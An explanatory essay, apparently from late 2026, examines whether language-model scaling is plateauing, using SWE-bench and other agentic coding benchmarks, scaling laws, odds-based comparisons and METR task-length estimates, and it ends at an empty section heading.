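# Is the scaling of large language models reaching a plateau? The evidence from agentic coding benchmarks

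## What is being asked, and how coding agents are tested

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, one fragment at a time. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). When developers release a new model, they publish its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, alongside the previous model's scores. The new score is often only a few points higher, so readers ask whether the gains from scaling have reached a plateau.

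Model releases in November 2026 gave evidence for either answer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 69.9 per cent on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3 per cent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Willison (2026), a daily user, was solving programming problems he had put off for years, but in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* he still could not decide whether Fable 5.2 was a turning point or "just another incremental improvement".

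TIME reported in late 2024 that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, thought the gains from bigger models had plateaued. Newport raised the question of a plateau again in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. By contrast, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that skills that matter to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

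### Three meanings of "plateau"

Someone who says scaling is reaching a plateau may mean that models improve less with each successive release, year, or unit of computing power. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false. The gain per year is the average gain per release times the number of releases that year, so a company that releases models more often can make smaller gains with each release and still improve its models more over the year.

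A hypothetical laboratory releases one model in its first year, which raises the pass rate on a benchmark (the share of tasks solved) from 30 to 42 per cent. In its second year it releases six models, each 3 percentage points better than the one before. It doubles its computing power in the first year and multiplies it by eight, or three doublings, in the second.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
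| Releases | 1 | 6 |
| Pass rate, start to end of year | 30% to 42% | 42% to 60% |
| Gain per release | 12 points | 3 points |
| Gain per year | 12 points | 18 points |
| Gain per doubling of computing power | 12 points | 6 points |

The measured rate of progress depends on whether gains are compared per release, over time or against spending. The gain from one release to the next has fallen to a quarter of what it was, but progress over time is 50% faster. Each doubling of spending now yields half as much gain, and the laboratory kept up its pace only by spending faster.

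Releases came close together in 2026. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates GPT-5.5 to April, GPT-5.6 to July and GPT-6 to early September, and GPT-6.2 followed in mid-November. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many different models, puts the half-life of a model in use at about six weeks. The 5.2-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra took roughly eleven weeks, which is a much faster pace than 5 points a year. If that pace continued, it would add about 25 points in a year, though it may not last and scores cannot exceed 100.

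The same release also shows why the third meaning needs care. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its higher score at less than a third of its predecessor's cost, according to OpenAI. That is a large improvement when measured by what a customer pays per task, but it doesn't show how much computing power OpenAI used to train the model. Claims about diminishing returns to scaling are usually about training compute.

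A small lead over a competitor is different from a plateau, though news reports often confuse the two. Companies can have similar scores while the whole group improves quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models of four companies were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a chess-style rating based on votes by human users. The same report found that frontier models, those at or near the best performance available, had gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI.

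### What a language model is, and where the computing power goes

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. If the text is an unfinished Python function that adds a and b, and it ends with "return a +", a good model gives a high probability to "b". The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, and it can produce a whole essay or computer program by repeating these steps.

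Developers can add computing power at three points. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model tries to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Pretraining a bigger model or using more text takes more computing power. When people first spoke of scaling, most meant scaling up pretraining, and Sutskever's remark about bigger models also referred to this stage.

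Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make the kind of output that led to success more likely. For programming, the score can come from running the code. More tasks and more attempts per task require more computing power, even if the model stays the same size.

The remaining place to add compute is inference, when the trained model works on a task. The model can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, check its own results, or make several attempts and choose among them. Unlike training, which the developer does once per model, inference uses compute on every task.

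OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, shows why the distinction matters. It beat the company's GPT-4o on several benchmarks, but people inside OpenAI reportedly called it "GPT-4o with reasoning". TIME took this to suggest that the underlying model was of similar scale. If so, the improvement did not come from a bigger pretrained model. In December 2026 OpenAI wrote that such reasoning models had been at the core of capability gains for two years. OpenAI was describing its own products, but its account fits the o1 case. Returns to pretraining could flatten while returns to the other two kept scores rising. A benchmark score combines the effects of all three, so a small gain alone is not enough to identify which has slowed.

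### One task, from bug report to grade

An agentic coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps, using tools, usually with automatic grading. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these benchmarks. It is built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Users report bugs or make requests by writing issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

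Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the pull requests that installed and ran properly and made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

One of them comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". Python raised an error because the function used a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The issue included the line where the crash happened and the few lines of code needed to reproduce it.

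The model starts from this report and a copy of SymPy from just before the human fix. A typical SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the average human solution changes 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. The model does not see the human solution or the tests that will grade its own.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness (or scaffold) to turn that text into actions. The harness gives the model tools and instructions and runs its commands. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one called SWE-Agent, which has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks the code for errors, and a search tool. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and adds the output to the text from which the model predicts its next command. On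 the SymPy task, a sensible approach would be to search for `kernS`, open the file, run the user's lines to see the crash, look for the path through the function on which `kern` never gets a value, edit the code, and run the lines again.

When the model stops, its edits become a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The grading software applies the patch to the old codebase and runs two groups of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should pass now. In the SymPy task, a single line checks that `kernS`, applied to the user's text, returns 2*x/(x-1). The second group holds regression tests, which passed both before and after the human fix and show whether the patch has broken something else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these. Every test in both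 groups must pass, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks one tested function elsewhere gets no credit.

A failure that Jimenez and colleagues examined shows how the grading works. Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted some text wrongly when a certain setting was on, and the task was to fix this. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained for the benchmark, edited the correct function, but its new code behaved as if the setting were always on. It therefore failed a test that ran with the setting off.

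In the 2023 experiments, the model received the issue and a selection of files and had to write its patch without running anything, so it was not an agent in today's sense. In the main experiments, a keyword search selected up to 27,000 tokens of files, and in almost half of the cases the selection included none of the files that needed editing. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks. A modern agent searches for files itself and can test a patch before submitting it, so later scores reflect better harnesses as well as better models.

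### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original tasks were nearly impossible because the issue was too vague to act on or the tests rejected valid solutions. In 2024 OpenAI, working with the benchmark's creators, hired 93 developers with Python experience to look for such tasks. They reviewed 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, chosen at random. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any of them was enough to remove the task.

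This screening was strict, and OpenAI conceded that it probably removed some sound tasks too. Reviewers flagged 38.3 per cent of the sample for vague issue descriptions and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests. Counting other faults as well, OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent of the sample, which left about 540 tasks. It then chose a final set of 500, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could and drawing the rest at random.

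GPT-4o solved 16 per cent of the original benchmark with the best harness OpenAI tried, and the same model solved 33.2 per cent of the new set of 500 tasks. The new set contained a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly the easier ones, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones.

The surviving tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. These estimates may be too low, because Brand and Denain cite a METR trial in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, though four tasks are a very small sample. The human fixes for tasks with that rating change five lines on average. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from a single project,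 the web framework Django, and 87 per cent are bug fixes. Brand and Denain concluded that a score near the maximum would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects unaided. It would be much weaker evidence that the model can design a new system or work in a company's private code.

### Why coding became the yardstick

Jimenez and colleagues chose programming because it is hard for models and easy to check. A test suite can grade a patch without an expert, whereas judging a legal memo takes a lawyer, and two lawyers may disagree. The same tests can also be reused on later models.

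Laboratories quickly adopted the benchmark. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of coding progress in frontier model announcements for about two years, and that its scores came to be used in sales presentations and purchasing decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes American and Chinese developers competing on it for small leads. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because of faulty tasks and leaked answers. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which OpenAI at first recommended as a successor, keeps the same format, requiring that the new tests pass and the old ones still do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still has a separate section on coding.

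The choice of benchmark affects what a plateau would mean. Reinforcement learning (RL) requires every attempt to be graded, and the kind of tests used in coding benchmarks can also do this during training. Coding is therefore a field where more computing power for RL should bring early gains. If scores stalled while the benchmark could still measure progress, that would be a bad sign for scaling in general. Rising scores are harder to generalise from, because much valuable work has no test suite.

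## What theory predicts for benchmark scores

In pretraining, researchers track how badly a model predicts the next token with a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token 90 per cent, the loss is 0.11. If it gave it 1 per cent, the loss is 4.6. The average over a large body of text falls as developers spend more computing power, and it falls regularly enough for a short formula to describe it:

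L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the average loss, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "the meeting was" may be followed by "long" or "dull", and the preceding text doesn't determine which. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

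*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured such curves for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It found that loss followed a power law in model size, in the amount of training text and in computing power. Its formula had no E, which later researchers added because it improved the fit, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024).

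Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more text. They gave each its own term:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6·N·D operations, so with fixed computing power, a bigger model must train on less text. The formula implied that existing large models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. For the computing power used to train one of them, Gopher, the best choice was a model a quarter of the size with four times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher. Kaplan's team had recommended bigger models and less text, and *Agentic Large Language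 Models* (2026) attributes this to extrapolation from the early part of training runs. A better training recipe lowered the loss with the same computing power, so the 2020 curve was not a limit on what that computing power could achieve.

### Diminishing returns are part of the law

The exponent a is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies a model's reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent.

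| Computing power | Reducible loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute drop gets smaller every time. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the same figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours and called it "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

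In the last column, progress slows at every step even though the law holds exactly, so diminishing returns in loss are not evidence that scaling has hit a wall. Such evidence would be a large model whose loss was clearly higher than the curve from smaller models predicted.

If a large model does worse than a scaling law predicts, that might mean only that the law was extrapolated too far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local description of experiments, with a slope that can differ from one setting to another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on training runs larger than those used to fit it and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew.

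### Why loss does not give the pass rate

Loss is an average over every token, but success on a coding task can depend on just one or two of them. In the SymPy fix, Python's grammar and the names already in the file determine most of the code, but whether the patch passes depends on where it assigns `kern` a value. Two models could have almost the same average loss on such a patch, yet one would pass and the other fail. A model could also lower its loss by getting better at predicting recipes, without fixing any more bugs.

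Reinforcement learning weakens the link further because it rewards finished attempts, not the prediction of ordinary text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that single-step measures were informative when models competed on short knowledge questions, but became less so once developers could train models with rewards on longer tasks.

The pass rate also has an upper limit of 100 per cent, so a model that improves steadily will trace an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. Item-response theory, a branch of statistics developed around school examinations, describes this curve by assigning each model an ability and each task a difficulty. The logarithm of the odds of success (the pass rate divided by the failure rate) rises in a straight line with ability minus difficulty. A pass rate of 80 per cent,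 for example, gives odds of 4.

A rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds of passing by 1.5 (from 1 to 1.5), while a rise from 90 to 95 per cent multiplies them by 2.1 (from 9 to 19). The 5-point gain is therefore the larger improvement in odds, and it halves the number of failures. If a model starts at 50 per cent and each new version multiplies its odds by 1.5, the pass rate goes to 60, 69, 77, 84, 88, 92 and 94 per cent. The first version gains 10 points and the seventh gains less than 3, although all seven improvements are equal in odds. Claude Fable 5.2's rise from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, a gain of 13.6 points, multiplied the odds by 1.8, which is less than the 2.1 for a rise from 90 to 95 per cent.

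Odds measure progress better than percentage points do, but still only roughly, because many of a benchmark's tasks may be about equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks, mostly in software, for which METR knows or has estimated how long a person needs. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A score can rise quickly when a model becomes able to solve a group of similarly difficult tasks, then stall once it has solved them, even if the model's rate of improvement hasn't changed.

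### How small gains can compound

A small gain in accuracy may matter more on a long task than on a short one. Sinha and colleagues start from a simple case. A task consists of n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is then p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps that the model completes half the time:

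n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. On a benchmark of 100-step tasks, the same change would lift the pass rate from 37 to 90 per cent. Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, from 99 to 99.5 to 99.75 per cent. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while scores on short tests appear to stagnate. This effect depends on high accuracy. Improving from 50 to 60 per cent per step extends the feasible task only from 1 step to about 1.4.

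This argument assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and tested it on a task that required no planning or memory. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

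All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the accuracy of the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent before its fifteenth turn. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Bigger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though all of them could do a single step.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. With a record full of correct answers, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more errors the models made next. Increasing model size did not fix this, but reasoning did. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were unaffected, even when every answer in the record was wrong.

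In a separate test, models had to add up many numbers in one turn. With at least 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning failed beyond six steps. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

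Coding agents also break the second assumption, which helps them. An agent that makes a bad edit can run the program, see the crash and try again. Suppose it errs on 1 per cent of steps but catches and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then do lasting damage, so the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69, even though it is no more accurate at each step. The formula still works if p is the probability that a step does no lasting damage, but a test of single steps doesn't measure that.

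### Ord's half-life and what became of it

Ord applied the compounding idea to realistic tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used METR's results on 170 tasks and measured each task's length by the minutes a human would need, instead of by steps. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

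The model implies that the task length for 80 per cent success is 0.32 times the length for 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes for 80 per cent and 59 minutes for 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across six agents, his curve fitted about as well as METR's, better for some and worse for others. It did not fit the human testers, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would give less than 1 per cent.

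Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that determines whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. He found k below 1 for every model, which means the risk falls. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

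The difference matters most where users need high reliability. With a constant hazard, an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 9 minutes 99 per cent of the time. With k at 0.6, it would reach that success rate only on tasks of about half a minute. Hamilton's curve and METR's fitted the data about equally well, so the data do not settle which to use, but Ord notes that the task length for 99 per cent success is one-twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's.

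The value of k also may not reflect how agents work, a problem Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose agents have a constant 50 per cent chance of success per hour on half of all tasks and a constant 90 per cent chance on the other half. Average success is 70 per cent on one-hour tasks, 53 per cent on two-hour tasks and 43 per cent on three-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate falls from 30 per cent in the first hour to 24 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the third, even though the rate for each task stays constant.

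Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot rule this out. He therefore used repeated runs of the same task, because when tasks vary in difficulty, an agent tends to succeed on both runs or fail on both. His main analyses found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, they suggested that the risk rises, as one would expect if one error makes others more likely. In the newer data, that result disappeared when he kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The result also depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and the same pattern would appear if difficulty grew faster than human working time.

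Despite these complications, the compounding argument still implies that where accuracy is already high, fewer lasting errors let an agent complete longer tasks. But we can't calculate how much longer from a two-point gain on a coding leaderboard.

### Why an S-curve can pass for an exponential

Task length has no ceiling at 100 per cent, so it can show exponential growth where a pass rate cannot. But growth that looks exponential may be the lower half of an S-curve. The standard S-curve is

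y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate, t the date and m the midpoint, after which growth slows. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is tiny beside the other term, and the formula reduces to K·e^(r(t − m)), a plain exponential. When the S-curve has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, that exponential is only 1 per cent higher. At 10 per cent of the ceiling it is 11 per cent higher, and at the midpoint it is twice as high. METR (2026) puts the error in its task-length estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. One model's result could therefore sit on either curve until growth was about to slow anyway. A long series of results helps, but whoever fits the curve must also estimate K, r and m, and can often move the ceiling out of the way.

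*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. It put the curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise error in hours and minutes, so the few longest results have the most influence, while METR fitted logarithms, in which every doubling counts equally. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present a plateau as a plausible but unproven alternative.

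They also explain how technologies that each plateau could together produce steady growth. In their second model, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the pretrained model and one for reasoning. When the first curve flattens, the second is still rising, so capability keeps growing until both have levelled off. They put the midpoint of the pretrained-model curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. On this account, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

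Later results count against the simple S-curve. The series that Nguyen and Fithian recalculated runs to Claude Mythos in May 2026 and still shows an exponential increase. These results can't test the two-part model, because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, two months after the series ends.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves: an exponential, two that could be faster than exponential, and one with a ceiling. All four matched past results about equally well, but their forecasts differed. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time by September 2028 under the exponential and by November 2027 under the fastest curve, but would almost never reach that level under the curve with a ceiling. METR suggested in reply that results going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or something slightly faster.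 When Moss added the older data, the four curves still fitted about equally well.

### What a plateau would look like in the data

If progress per release were reaching a plateau, successive models from one developer would each multiply the odds by less than the model before, on a benchmark where scores could still rise substantially. The hypothetical laboratory in the first section still shows a slowdown per release when its scores are converted to odds. Its first-year release multiplied the odds by 1.7, while its six second-year releases multiplied them by about 1.13 each.

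For progress per year to plateau, the yearly growth multiple would have to shrink. On a logarithmic chart of task length, where exponential growth is a straight line, the line would then bend downward. A rise from one hour to two and then to three over equal periods would produce such a bend, though few people would call it a standstill. Because the estimates can be off by a factor of two, the bend would have to last for several releases before anyone could trust it.

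For computing power, the quantity to plot is the gain per doubling. The scaling law for pretraining predicts some decline in this gain, so the sign of trouble would be reducible loss falling by less than the usual percentage for each tenfold increase in computing power, regardless of coding scores.

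## Scores of successive models on coding leaderboards

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified have the longest series of scores among agentic coding benchmarks. The best published pass rate rose from 2 to 97 per cent in less than three years. In the table below, the two scores from mid-2025 are from *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, where Kaliaperumal (2026) compiled them. The next three are scores that Anthropic reported for its own models, as listed in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. The last two are from *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the leaderboard of Vals AI, an independent testing company.

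| Date | Model | Pass rate | Task set | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Original | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | Verified | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | Verified | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Verified | Anthropic |
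| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | Verified | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | Verified | Vals AI |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Verified | Vals AI |

The task set changed after the first row, and harnesses changed throughout. Some of the early rise came from harnesses alone. According to the SWE-bench team's timeline, the SWE-agent harness raised the score on the original tasks to 12.47 per cent in March 2024, five months after Claude 2's result.

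For the final figure, Kaliaperumal cites Vals AI and puts the best independently measured scores at 96 to 97 per cent. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives 97.00 per cent as of 1 September, the same figure and date as Vals AI's leaderboard, so this is probably not a separate measurement. Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because it is saturated, meaning the top scores are too close to the maximum to separate models.

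Scores looked flat before the last jump. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent in November 2025 and 80.8 in February 2026, and Google reported 80.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models released up to March 2026 and found that the top five coding scores fell within 1.3 points, while the same five models differed by 9.1 points on a test of graduate-level science. Amin took this as a sign that the coding benchmark was close to saturation. Four months later the best models scored above 95, so 80 per cent was not the ceiling. The jump may overstate how much the models had improved at programming, because OpenAI had already abandoned the benchmark over faulty tests and memorised answers.

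The late gains came mostly from longer tasks, because models could already solve most of the short ones by late 2025. According to Vals AI, Opus 4.5 solved 88 per cent of the tasks that a person could do in under 15 minutes, but only 40 per cent of the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours. Opus 5 solved 98 per cent of the short tasks and 90 per cent of the long ones.

### The Claude Opus models, release by release

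Vals AI tested five successive Claude Opus models with the same harness. The table below lists Anthropic's own figures for an earlier upgrade above the Vals AI results. An asterisk marks Anthropic's figures because the company tested the models under different conditions.

| Model | Pass rate | Points gained | Months elapsed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025)* | 72.5% | | | |
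| Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* | 80.9% | 8.4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 76.4% | | | |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 78.2% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 82.0% | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (by early July 2026) | 88.6% | 6.6 | | 1.7 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.0% | 8.4 | 3.3 since Opus 4.7 | 4.2 |

The steps to Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 each added 8.4 points. The first took six months, with a minor update, Opus 4.1, in between, and removed about three in ten failures. The second took less than 3.3 months and cut failed tasks from 57 to 15, a reduction of nearly three quarters. The step to Opus 5 was only slightly bigger in points than the one to Opus 4.8 (8.4 against 6.6), but it raised the odds of solving a task far more.

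In the Vals AI rows, the odds multiple grows with each release, which is the opposite of a plateau. The last multiple is uncertain, though, because near 100 per cent a small change in the score changes the odds a lot. If Opus 5 had failed 20 tasks instead of 15, the multiple would be 3.1 instead of 4.2. Vals AI also labels Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "Thinking" but not the later models, so the settings may have differed. The series ends with Opus 5 because Vals AI retired the test before Opus 5.5 came out in September.

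### Developers' own scores and independent runs

When developers announce a model, they choose the harness and settings for its test. For its Bash Only comparison in February 2026, the SWE-bench team instead ran the current models on Verified in one simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, in which a model can only type Bash commands into a terminal. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the ten highest scores. Vals AI uses the same harness. Three models have scores from their developers, the SWE-bench team and Vals AI.

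| Model | Developer | Bash Only | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 75.8% | 74.2% |

The independent scores are 3 to 6 points below the developers'. The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 matters more to a debate about small gains. Anthropic reported a loss of 0.1 points, the SWE-bench team measured a loss of 1.2, and Vals AI measured a gain of 1.8. The largest of these changes amounts to nine tasks, and even two runs with the same harness produced opposite rankings of the two models.

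SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark than Verified, separated Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 more clearly. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, tests models on it in a uniform harness with no special tools. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.5 scored 51.4 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 per cent, a gain of 5.3 points between two models that had seemed level on Verified. Anthropic's own figures show a smaller gain, from 51.6 to 53.4 per cent.

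The common harness also changed the ranking of competitors. GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro by 57.7 to 53.4 per cent in the developers' figures, but trailed by 50.5 to 56.7 per cent in the CAIS runs, partly because GPT models do better in OpenAI's own harness. A new model's lead of a few points over a rival's announced score is therefore weak evidence of either model's ability.

Mixed sources also affect the best-known estimate of the overall trend. Kaliaperumal took 14 results on Verified, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49 per cent in October 2024 to Opus 5's 97 per cent in July 2026, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of success. The odds grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a series of models that started at 50 per cent would reach 85 per cent after one year and 97 per cent after two. The fitted line accounts for 78 per cent of the variation in the log odds.

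The earlier points in this fit include developers' own scores, while those from July 2026 are Vals AI's. Developers' scores tend to be higher, so mixing the two probably makes the rise look slower than it was. For example, Kaliaperumal reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, beat GPT-5 by about 18 points, but this compares Luna's score from Vals AI with OpenAI's own 74.9 per cent for GPT-5. On Vals AI's leaderboard, the gap between the two models is 24 points.

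The bigger problem is the assumption of a steady rate. In Vals AI's runs, OpenAI's scores rose from 69.0 per cent for GPT-5 to 82.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 in eight and a half months. That multiplied the odds of success by 2.1, a rate of about threefold a year. Eleven weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2 per cent, which multiplied the odds by a further 5.3. No single growth rate fits both periods. Kaliaperumal presents the 5.8-fold figure as an indication of scale and warns against treating it as a stable law.

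### SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and ProgramBench

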